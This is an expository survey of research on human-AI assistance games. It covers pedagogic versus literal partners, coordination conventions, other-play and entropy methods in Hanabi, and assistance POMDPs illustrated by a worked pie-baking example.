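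At the fixed point, the human is pedagogic, meaning that she considers what the robot will learn from her actions, and the robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her actions assuming she does this. A literal human pursues her goal without considering what the robot will learn, and a literal robot interprets her actions on that basis. The pedagogic human informs the robot only as far as doing so helps them make the meal.

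The kitchen in the 2017 paper has spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both soup and salad need chopped tomatoes and sliced, toasted bread. For soup, the players also purée the tomatoes and leave out the spinach, while for salad they chop the spinach and include it. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In the paper's example, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad, and she waits on the second turn.

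A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach at that point, so a pragmatic robot infers from the human's waiting that she wants soup, revises its belief and completes the recipe. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails because it assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe. Under that assumption, she could wait even if she wanted salad, leaving the spinach to the robot.

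As an invented example, suppose the robot gives salad a probability of 80% and soup 20%, and a human who wants soup would wait 90% of the time. If the robot thinks a human who wants salad would wait only 5% of the time, seeing her wait raises its probability of soup to about 82%. If it thinks a human who wants salad would wait half the time, the probability of soup rises only to about 31%, and the robot keeps making salad.

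In the 2018 kitchen the human also uses waiting as a signal, but there it means that she wants a sandwich rather than soup. She makes tomatoes when she wants soup. When she wants a sandwich, she waits to avoid making an ingredient that the robot might misread. The meaning of a wait depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out exactly when a literal robot can't be corrected. Suppose that in their block game the robot starts with a probability of 1/5 that the human wants the wide shape. She does want it, so she puts a block at the side. A literal human who wanted the mixed shape would be indifferent between the two moves, so the robot expects that she would play side half the time. Its probability for wide rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, and it puts its own block on top. If she plays top instead, she rules out the wide shape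 herself. Whenever the robot's starting probability is below 1/3, no move of hers gets her the wide shape, however rational the robot thinks she is.

The pragmatic robot, which always plays side in this game, gives her a way to get either shape. But if the person isn't in fact signalling, it can be the worse partner. These are the chances of completing the right shape when she wants wide one time in five:

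| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

A literal human who wants the mixed shape places a side block half the time, and the pragmatic robot then ruins the shape by adding a second side block. Both matched pairs are Nash equilibria, as A–A and B–B are in the four-cell game.

### How well the simulated cooks did

For a harder version of their kitchen, with four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which is wanted, Fisac and colleagues computed how often the pair cooks the right one. The IRL row pairs a literal human with a literal robot, and the other row pairs a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot:

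| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Joint solution | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

At β = 5, a pedagogic human who makes some mistakes does better with her robot than a perfectly rational literal human does with hers. But every human in the table is simulated and follows the formula that the method assumes, and both the human and the robot differ between the two rows. The table shows that a matched teacher and interpreter outperform a matched pair of literal players, but not how well either robot would do with a given person.

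Malik and colleagues mixed the partners, again in simulation, with 3 ingredients and 4 recipes. They trained the robot for one of four kinds of human and then paired it with each kind. The entries are the share of meals that came out right:

| Actual human | Robot trained for pedagogic, rational | Trained for pedagogic, noisy | Trained for literal, rational | Trained for literal, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
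| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour matters much more here than the robot's model of her. Whichever robot she works with, a pedagogic human gets more meals right than a literal one. The researchers conclude that pedagogic behaviour makes the pair robust to her mistakes. They found the same pattern in a follow-up with 20 simulated behaviours, including some biased towards waiting, which is awkward when a wait can be a signal.

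The differences between robots are harder to interpret. With a rational literal human, the robot trained for that human gets 70% right, and the robot trained for a pedagogic human gets 74%. The first robot is supposed to be the best response, which no other robot can beat, so either its solution was only approximate or the 4-point difference is chance. The experiment therefore gives no sign that a robot does worse by assuming a literal human is pedagogic, though the block game proves that this can happen. The clearest mismatch is in the other direction, where the robot trained for a noisy literal human gets only 75% right with a human who signals clearly, while the other three robots get almost everything right.

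### Twelve people and two robots

In an appendix, Malik and colleagues report a "very preliminary" pilot study in which twelve people, ten men and two women aged 18 to 25, cooked with virtual robots on a computer. Ten of the twelve had a technical background. The kitchen had three ingredients and each player had two turns, so no one could finish a recipe alone. The robot moved first. Each participant worked with one robot trained on the joint solution and one trained with IRL, with the order balanced across participants. They cooked four times with each robot, once each with 2, 3, 4 and 5 possible recipes.

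Across all the tasks, the joint-solution robot did only marginally better than the IRL robot (p = 0.08). Its advantage depended on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). It was significantly more successful with 5 recipes, but there was no real difference with 2, 3 or 4. Participants rated the joint-solution robot higher on every scale, including fluency, trust and capability. Nine of the twelve found it easier to work with, and ten preferred it. One participant found the IRL robot easier but still preferred the joint-solution robot because he felt more "understood".

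The result with 5 recipes comes from 24 meals, one per person with each robot. The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. These labels helped the joint solution by supplying some of the advance coordination that the optimal pair assumes, and they may also have affected the ratings. The researchers add that technically minded people may have understood the two robots better than others would, and that teaching may be easier in a task this short.

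Even so, the labels don't seem to have changed much of what people did. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said that with either robot she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. The literal robot was therefore working with her using a model of people that did not allow for her strategy.

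## Buttons and levers with several equally good conventions

A robot can fail even with a human who signals clearly if they use different codes. Fisac and colleagues give a simple case at the end of their cooking paper. A person presses a red or blue button, and the robot then picks up a red or blue object. The robot could read each button as a request for the object of the same color or of the other color. The first reading feels more natural. But if the person believes that the robot uses the second, she should press blue when she wants the red object, and a robot that expects this should respond to blue by picking up the red object.

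Suppose the pair earns 1 point for the right object and nothing for the wrong one, and she is equally likely to want either. Call the matching code straight and the other one crossed. The expected rewards are:

| | Robot reads straight | Robot reads crossed | Robot ignores the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human signals straight | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Human signals crossed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Both matched pairs are joint optima. They are also conventions in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) summarises as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. A mismatched pair gets the wrong object every time, although the two have the same goal, know the same rules and each follow a policy that would be perfect with another partner. The robot in such a pair would do better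 to ignore the buttons. When the human presses blue for the red object, a robot that reads the buttons straight becomes certain that she wants the blue one. Careful reasoning does not prevent this coordination failure, because the robot starts from the wrong model of the human.

The fixed-point method from the previous section doesn't determine which code to use. With β = 5, a human who expects a straight robot presses the matching button 99.3% of the time. A red press therefore raises the robot's belief in the red object from 50% to 99.3%, and it picks up the red object, as she expected. The crossed code gives the same numbers. In the kitchen, a designer can start the calculation from a literal human, because chopping spinach helps to make a salad whatever the robot concludes. A button press only sends a signal, so a literal human has no preference between the buttons and isn't a useful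 starting point.

### Asking for staples by making paperclips

In the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's signals have some value of their own. The human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The optimal policy pair uses the straight code, in which the robot makes 90 of whichever item the human made two of. In the crossed code, the robot makes 90 of the other item. In both codes, it makes 50 of each if the human made one of each. The arithmetic below follows from the game's payoffs and does not come from the paper.

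If the robot reads the crossed code, the human's three choices are worth:

- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ;
- one of each: 51;
- two paperclips: 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ.

Her best response is to make two paperclips when θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), two staples when it is above 49/88 (about 0.557), and one of each in between. If the robot knows this and sees two staples, its mean estimate of θ is about 0.78. Making 90 paperclips then has an expected reward of about 70, compared with 50 for the even batch, so the crossed reading is the robot's best response. The same holds for two paperclips by symmetry, so the crossed pair is a Nash equilibrium.

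Without the option of making one of each, the crossed pair would earn the larger of 2 + 88θ and 90 − 88θ, which averages 2 + 88 × 3/4 = 68. The option adds the area of a triangle with base 10/88 and height 5, about 0.28, so the pair averages 68.28. The straight pair averages 69.27. The crossed pair averages about a point less because its human makes the item she values less.

A mismatch costs far more. Suppose the human signals straight and the robot reads crossed. When θ is below 41/92 she makes two staples and the robot adds 90 paperclips, so they earn 2 + 88θ. The result is a mirror image when θ is above 51/92, and in between they still earn 51. The average is

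2 × ∫₀^(41/92) (2 + 88θ) dθ + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 19.26 + 5.54 = 24.80.

If she signals using the crossed convention and the robot reads her signal using the straight one, they earn 92θ when θ is below 39/88, 92(1 − θ) when θ is above 49/88, and 51 in between. The average is 92 × (39/88)² + 51 × 10/88 ≈ 23.87.

| | Robot reads straight | Robot reads crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Human signals straight | 69.27 | 24.80 |
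| Human signals crossed | 23.87 | 68.28 |

A robot that always made 50 of each, regardless of the demonstration, would earn about 51.5, twice as much as a mismatched pair. The three demonstrations can be matched one-to-one with the three batches in six ways, and the same check shows that all six are equilibria, worth between 68.28 and 69.27. It therefore makes little difference which matching the human and robot use, as long as they use the same one.

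### What could select a convention

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the players will reach. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compare equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one when the players are unsure of each other. If each player has two options, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. This product is (69.27 − 24.80) × (69.27 − 23.87) ≈ 2,019 for the straight code and (68.28 − 24.80) × (68.28 − 23.87) ≈ 1,931 for the crossed code. The straight code is therefore risk-dominant, and it is also payoff-dominant because both players earn 69.27 rather than 68.28.

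Payoff dominance and risk dominance always agree when two players share one reward and have two options each. Risk dominance compares the product of the players' losses from deviating at each equilibrium. Those losses are measured down to the same two mismatched outcomes, so the equilibrium with the higher reward has the larger product. The well-known conflicts between the criteria arise in games where the players' rewards differ. The straight code's advantage is slight, though. A human choosing between the two codes should use the straight one if she thinks there is at least a 49% chance that the robot reads it that way, so a small doubt about the robot would be enough to change her choice. In the button game, the two codes tie on both criteria.

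People would nevertheless choose the straight code for the buttons almost without thinking. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains such choices by focal points, options that stand out to everyone involved. In his famous example, two friends have lost each other in New York City and must each guess where the other will go. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on focal points in the same way, and think robots will need to allow for this. The straight code stands out because the colours match, which the payoff table doesn't show. A designer who relies on this has to know what users will notice. If the red button sits next to the blue object, colour and position suggest different readings.

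The partners could also agree on a convention beforehand, and calculating an optimal pair assumes that they do. For two buttons, one line in the manual would be enough. A code for a long task, where the meaning of a wait depends on everything that has happened so far, is much harder to write down or remember.

If the partners meet repeatedly and can see what went wrong, they can learn a convention. In Boutilier's 1999 work on multiagent planning, agents with no prior agreement choose at random among the optimal actions until they happen to coordinate. With two codes they match half the time, so they should expect one failure before their first success. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller's *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990) studies repeated coordination between players who have no shared names for their actions. The players' history can supply the names, since "the one we both chose last time"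 picks out a single action for both of them. (The section on people who adapt to the robot covers algorithms that limit the loss along the way.)

### Ten levers and a stranger

None of this helps two strangers who meet once and have no shared names for things. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) designed a game for this situation. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they earn its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing.

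The game has nine joint optima, one for each lever with a reward of 1. Nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so two strangers can only choose among them at random, which means they match one time in nine and get 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one with a reward of 0.9, so it stands out, and they get 0.9 if both pull it. Strangers should therefore both pull the tenth lever, which is an equilibrium but not a joint optimum.

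A player doesn't need much confidence in the stranger's reasoning to pull the tenth lever. Suppose she thinks the stranger pulls it with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. The tenth lever earns her 0.9q on average and any other earns (1 − q)/9, so she should pull the tenth whenever q is above about 11%.

Both of the usual ways to solve an assistance game lead to the wrong lever. An algorithm that looks for the joint optimum returns one of the nine. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a best response to partners trained that way also picks one of the nine, because such partners never pull the tenth lever.

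With more rounds, the players could each start with a random lever among the nine and, after a mismatch, choose at random between the two levers they just pulled. This method applies Crawford and Haller's idea and leads to about 1.8 failures on average before the first match. If the players then kept pulling the lever they matched on, after 18 rounds their expected total would exceed that of a pair earning 0.9 every round.

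### How other-play uses symmetry

Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself and improves through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward). Self-play searches for a joint optimum, so in the lever game it settles on one of the nine levers, and agents from separate training runs usually settle on different ones. Researchers measure the resulting loss in performance by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs.

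Hu and colleagues modified self-play to prevent this. Their method, other-play, starts from the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth is not. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(π_1, π_2). Other-play maximises

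E_φ[J(π_1, φ(π_2))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π_2) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. If both policies say "pull lever 3", the relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine levers equally often, and the score is 1/9. If both say "pull the tenth lever", no relabelling changes it and the score is 0.9. In practice, the developer gives each agent its own random relabelling in every training game and then trains as usual.

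Exchanging the two buttons is a symmetry because neither does anything by itself. The straight and crossed codes therefore both score 1/2 under other-play, which has no reason to use the buttons. Other-play needs a safe alternative, like the tenth lever. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game that has one. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a signal on or off, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. Bob then guesses, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Either player can instead end the game for 1 point. The two signalling codes earn 10 with a matching partner and −10 with a mismatched one, so they average 0 under other-play. Showing the animal always earns 7, so other-play chooses that.

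### Other-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good players agree on extra meanings for them. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play can use the 120 ways of relabelling them.

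The researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. They started from the strongest self-play method of the time and added other-play, an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable, or both:

| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
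| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores hardly differed, but the base method's agents did very badly in cross-play. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed most of this loss and barely lowered self-play scores. Card prediction alone did slightly better in cross-play without using any symmetry, so part of the benefit came from agents relying more on what they know about the cards.

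The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, without being told anything about either. Pairs with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, while pairs with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85%. Two people played each deck, one with each agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = 0.004). An earlier hand-written agent had scored about 15 points with people, so the other-play agent roughly matched it without anyone programming it to suit human players.

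The self-play agent in this study scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it scored 9.15 with people. A good cross-play score therefore doesn't guarantee good play with humans.

### Conventions that other-play leaves in place

Other-play rules out only conventions that change under the symmetries it is given. One other-play agent in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code is arbitrary, but relabelling the colours does not change it. The crossed code in the office-supplies game also survives, because it is unchanged by a symmetry of the game that exchanges staples with paperclips and θ with 1 − θ. Other-play would still select the straight code because it earns more, but the margin is only 1.4%, so a training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could end with either.

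Treutlein and colleagues prove that the problem remains even when training is perfect. In their example, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and they see each other's first pull. They can't tell the levers apart beforehand, so they pull at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their pull or both switching levers. Each plan earns 0.5 on average, and both are optimal under other-play. If one player repeats and the other switches, they earn −0.5 on average. In their experiments, training produced the two plans equally often, so two players trained separately would average 0, the same as if they pulled at random in both rounds.

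Boutilier's agents and Crawford and Haller's players avoid this by repeating an action once it has worked. Repeating is also a convention, even though it feels natural, and the payoffs don't favour it over switching.

As a remedy, Treutlein and colleagues propose that all designers break ties between policies with the same rule. They used a random neural network, built from a shared seed, to assign each policy a number, and kept the policy with the highest number. They prove that this is optimal for players who cannot share labels, and it came close to the best possible cross-play score in two small games. But they consider it unsatisfactory, since a shared random seed is another arbitrary agreement made in advance. They suggest that designers should be allowed to share the general idea of an algorithm but not its seeds, parameters or code, though they admit that this distinction is hard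 to make precise.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still play well together when their code differs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, they built 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, a newer cooperative game, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 with each other and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a negligible difference. The test covered one game and one training algorithm, and a single team wrote all 22 versions, so versions written by separate companies from the same description might differ more.

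Other-play also needs someone to supply the symmetries. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them is computationally hard. Messy real tasks may have few exact symmetries, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that agents also coordinate using a signal of what both are attending to, which still works when there is no symmetry to exploit.

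### What replaced it

By 2026 other methods had outperformed other-play in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues introduced off-belief learning in 2021. In its first stage, an agent reads its partner's past actions only for their literal content, much like the literal robot in the kitchen. Later stages add interpretation. Cui and colleagues instead used k-level reasoning, where each level of agent learns to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues had scored no more than 2.5 points in cross-play with this method in 2020, but Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the levels at the same time.

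The method of Forkel and colleagues is simpler. Many training algorithms include an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably, to encourage exploration. In ordinary self-play, a slight chance preference for one code tends to grow, because each agent adapts to the other's preference. A large bonus keeps both agents random enough to stop this. After training, each agent simply takes the action it considers most likely. Raising the weight on the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 had little effect on self-play in two-player Hanabi but a large one on cross-play:

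| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, entropy weight 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Standard training, entropy weight 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Off-belief learning, six levels | 24.35 | 24.30 |

Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries without anyone having to list them. They first claimed the same for training in finite steps, but withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in the proof.

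The bonus can also prevent coordination. If Alice loses 8 points instead of 3 for showing Bob the animal, she should still show it, for a return of 2. But a Bob who acts very randomly during training often guesses wrong even after seeing the animal, so Alice learns to bail out for 1 point. With a smaller bonus, the agents go back to inventing codes. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

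### Partners who already have conventions

All these methods assume that the partner has been trained for strangers too. People who play Hanabi often already share conventions. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player games from an online community whose members use a published set of conventions. They trained networks to imitate the players, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for drifting away from the human style. The resulting "human proxies" stand in for people as test partners. The researchers released 1,858 of the two-player games for others to train on and tested several agents with the proxies:

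| Agent | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 |
| Best response to a human model | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Best response to a human model | the full dataset | 22.59 |
| Another human proxy | the full dataset | 22.76 |

These scores are not comparable with those in Hu and colleagues' 2020 human study, because a team that makes three mistakes gets zero here but kept its points there. Other-play's median score was 19, well above its average, so its games tended to go either quite well or very badly.

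For the "best response" rows, the researchers trained a network to imitate the human games, then trained an agent to play with that network while keeping it fixed. With the full dataset, this agent did almost as well as the proxies do with each other, but with 1,858 games it did worse than off-belief learning, which uses no human data. The benefit of training with a fixed human model therefore depended heavily on how good the model was. The full-data agent also had an advantage because its human model was trained on the same games as the proxies that tested it.

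Telling an agent the conventions also helps. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 with the proxies when its prompt described only the state of the game, and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the community's conventions. Each figure comes from only 100 games, and newer models may do much better. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models on games like the buttons game, including a miniature Hanabi whose payoffs the researchers changed to create two equally good conventions and a safe fallback. The original miniature Hanabi had a single best policy, so players did not have to choose between conventions.

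## Baking a pie with the person treated as part of the environment

When an agent trains with a fixed imitation of human Hanabi players, its partner, like the deck of cards, is unpredictable but follows fixed probabilities. Rohin Shah and colleagues built a general account of assistance on this idea in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), using baking a pie as one of their examples.

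Shah, the paper's first author, described the example in an interview with the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, and ask her which filling to add. To find this plan, the robot has to predict that Alice will come home and answer. She doesn't have to follow her half of an optimal joint policy or know anything about the robot's plan.

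### Turning two players into one

Shah and colleagues' assistance problem consists of an assistance game and a given human policy π_H, and its solution is the robot's best response to π_H. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had already included the person's policy as a component of their hidden-goal problem, alongside the states and rewards. They note that this policy "need not be optimal in any sense", so the mathematics applies to a clumsy Alice as well as to an expert.

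An assistance problem becomes a POMDP, a planning problem for the robot alone, in five steps:

1. Take the pair (s, θ) as the state. The robot sees s but not θ, which never changes.
2. Keep only the robot's actions.
3. Treat the human's actions as chance events. If the robot takes a_R in state (s, θ), the probability that she takes a_H and the world moves to s′ is π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), where T is the game's transition rule.
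4. Average the reward over her actions: r(s, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
5. After each step, let the robot observe s′ and a_H.

A robot policy π_R has expected return J(π_H, π_R) in this POMDP, so an optimal policy is a best response to π_H. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with this result and call the POMDP an assistance POMDP. The robot chooses only its own actions, so it doesn't have to search over rules for the human as the kitchen coordinator does.

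Step 3 works only if π_H stays the same whatever policy the robot adopts. If Alice's policy changed with the robot's policy, the probabilities in step 3 would depend on the robot's policy, and the problem would no longer be a POMDP. She can still react to what the robot does. For example, once the robot has asked a question, the question is part of the state, and π_H gives the probability of each answer. If her behaviour depends on more of the past, the designer can add whatever she remembers to the state. Fern and colleagues assume a person without memory only for simplicity.

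The robot updates its belief about θ as in the kitchen, except that the human's choices no longer depend on what the robot believes:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) × b(θ).

Because π_H is an input here, there is no fixed point to find, and the update is ordinary arithmetic.

### A plan for the pie

To see what such a robot does, we can put invented numbers on the pie:

- The right pie is worth 10 and a wrong one 0.
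- The crust takes an hour, and Alice will be home in an hour. Adding the filling takes no time.
- If Alice has to wait an hour for her pie, the pair loses 2 points.
- The robot's prior is 50% apple, 30% blueberry and 20% cherry.
- When Alice gets home, she takes out the peeler 80% of the time if she wants apple and 5% of the time otherwise.
- Asking her costs 1 point, because it interrupts her, and she always answers truthfully.

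The last two lines describe π_H. Suppose the robot has made the crust and Alice takes out the peeler. The weights for the three fillings are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the probability of apple is 0.4/0.425, or about 94%. The robot can add the most likely filling at once or ask first:

| The robot sees | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry | Value of filling at once | Value of asking first |
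|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice takes out the peeler | 94% | 4% | 2% | 9.4 | 9 |
| she doesn't | 17% | 50% | 33% | 5.0 | 9 |

If the peeler comes out, the robot should make an apple pie without asking, although it isn't certain. Otherwise it should ask. Compared with simpler plans, this one earns:

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Make the crust and add apple before Alice is home | 5.00 |
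| Wait for Alice, ask her, then make the pie | 7.00 |
| Make the crust, then ask her | 9.00 |
| Make the crust, watch her, and ask only if the peeler stays in the drawer | 9.18 |

Nobody told the robot to start with the crust or to watch the drawer. Both follow from maximising the expected reward with this π_H.

### What reward learning leaves out

Shah contrasts assistance with reward learning, in which one module infers what the human wants, as a probability distribution over reward functions, and a separate module then maximises expected reward under that distribution without asking anything more. IRL is an example, because it assumes that the robot sees complete demonstrations before it does the task. The distinction is about what a finished system does, and developers can train either kind using human feedback.

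In the pie game, a reward learner waits for Alice, asks her, and only then starts the crust, so it earns 7. A designer could tell it to make the crust first, but then the designer would have done the planning. An assistant can plan around an answer it expects later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses an extreme case, in which the robot learns the true reward function after a fixed time and can learn nothing about it before then. The best robot in that game balances the reward it expects against its ability to pursue many possible goals once it knows which is right. Making the crust keeps all three pies possible, while adding apples early rules out two.

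An assistant also asks only questions that matter to its plans. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function. It first asks when she likes to have dinner, then what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens landed. Every answer would tell it something about θ. But a robot that also predicts what it will be doing can see that it probably won't need the answer about aliens, and can wait to ask until it does. In the pie game, the robot that has seen the peeler doesn't ask about the filling, because the answer would change its action only 6% of the time.

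An assistant can also learn from people's actions while it helps them. In another of Shah's examples, a robot clearing the dirty dishes notices that the human is collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. The assistant helps with the pie she is making now, whereas a reward learner could watch her bake once and help the next time.

Shah and colleagues also prove that reward learning is equivalent to a special case of assistance, which they call two-phase communicative assistance. Roughly, the robot and the human first exchange information, and then the robot acts without asking further questions. Once the robot can learn nothing more, its best option is to maximise expected reward under its current belief, which is what the acting module does. The office-supplies game has two phases but isn't communicative, because the items the human makes while teaching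 count towards the reward.

The argument concerns ideal agents. Shah says the paper sets out the mathematics and examines whether the optimal behaviour is the behaviour we want, leaving aside how to achieve it in practice. Taking the human policy as given suits this comparison because both robots face the same Alice, so any difference in reward comes from the robots.

### Why designers fix the human, and what it costs

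People who build assistants have other reasons to treat the person as part of the environment, one being that they control only the robot. Fern and colleagues have the developer supply models of the application and the person, or a way to learn them, and a planner then decides when and how to help.

The planner's answer then depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose Alice also uses the peeler for potatoes, so she takes it out 40% of the time when she wants blueberry or cherry. A robot that still assumes 5% sees the peeler on 60% of evenings, and on a third of those it makes an apple pie that she doesn't want. It averages 7.6 points, while asking every time would average 9. With the correct figure, seeing the peeler would raise its belief in apple only to 67%, and it would ask.

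If the designer assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, no action has probability zero, so the robot can always update its belief. But the size of the update depends on how the designer counts actions, which can mislead the robot. Suppose Alice can take out a peeler or a bowl, with β = 1. If she wants apple, the peeler is worth 2 to her and the bowl 0, and if she wants cherry, both are worth 0. She takes the peeler 88% of the time when she wants apple and 50% when she wants cherry, a ratio of about 1.8 in favour of apple. If the drawer holds three identical peelers and the designer counts each as a separate action, the figures become 96% and 75%, and the ratio drops to about 1.3, although nothing about Alice has changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by treating actions with equivalent effects as one.

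Designers can also estimate human behaviour from data, but they can't collect data on how people would behave in an optimal pair that no one has played. Fern and colleagues' assistant learns both the person's policy and how often she has each goal. To be useful early on, it starts from a prior that favours policies close to optimal, then corrects it as it observes her. In tests with people, the approach substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like environments and in a desktop tool that predicts which folder a user wants and offers shortcuts.

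In a folder search, the user ends up at her goal, so the data eventually show what she wanted. In other tasks the robot may never observe θ, and then it has to infer both the person's goals and her habits from the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the apple pie may like apple, or may prefer cherry and always reach for the nearest dish. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation can't always separate goals from habits. The robot can choose between the explanations by assuming that people are close to optimal, but it will sometimes choose wrongly. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that this assumption can fail when people are still learning what they like. For example, someone trying cherry pie for the first time may not prefer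 it.

With the human's policy fixed, the designer can use any planning or learning method made for a single agent, including the deep reinforcement learning that Laidlaw and colleagues use for large building tasks. But finding the best assistant is still hard. Fern and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete even when the world itself is deterministic. Ordinary POMDPs are only NP-complete in a deterministic world, but here the person's random choices keep the problem PSPACE-complete.

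They get better results by assuming more about her. In their helper-action model, the assistant offers help with one particular action before each of her moves. If that action suits her goal, she accepts and the pair earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise she carries on without penalty. On average, the total reward of an assistant that looks only one step ahead falls short of that of an assistant that knows the goal by at most the entropy of the goal distribution. The prior over pies has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, so the robot would miss fewer than two bonuses on average, however long the task. The guarantee requires that the person be competent on her own, that she notice every helpful offer, and that unhelpful offers never hurt her.

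Fixing π_H also fixes the convention, so the designer doesn't have to choose one separately. If the person presses the red button for the red object, the robot should take a red press to mean the red object. Several robot policies may be best responses to π_H, but they all earn the same reward with this person, so the designer can use any of them. However, real users may follow a different convention from the one the designer wrote into π_H.

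If Alice's policy is fixed, the model can't include any reason for her to teach the robot. In the pie game, she habitually takes out the peeler 80% of the time when she wants apple, and she would do so just as often with a robot that ignored it. If she knew how the robot interprets the peeler, she could take it out every time she wanted apple and never otherwise. The robot would then make apple pie without asking whenever she wanted it and ask on the other evenings, for an average of 9.5 points, the best any pair can do with this signal. The robot's policy would be the same as before, so the pair can gain the extra 0.32 points only if Alice changes hers.

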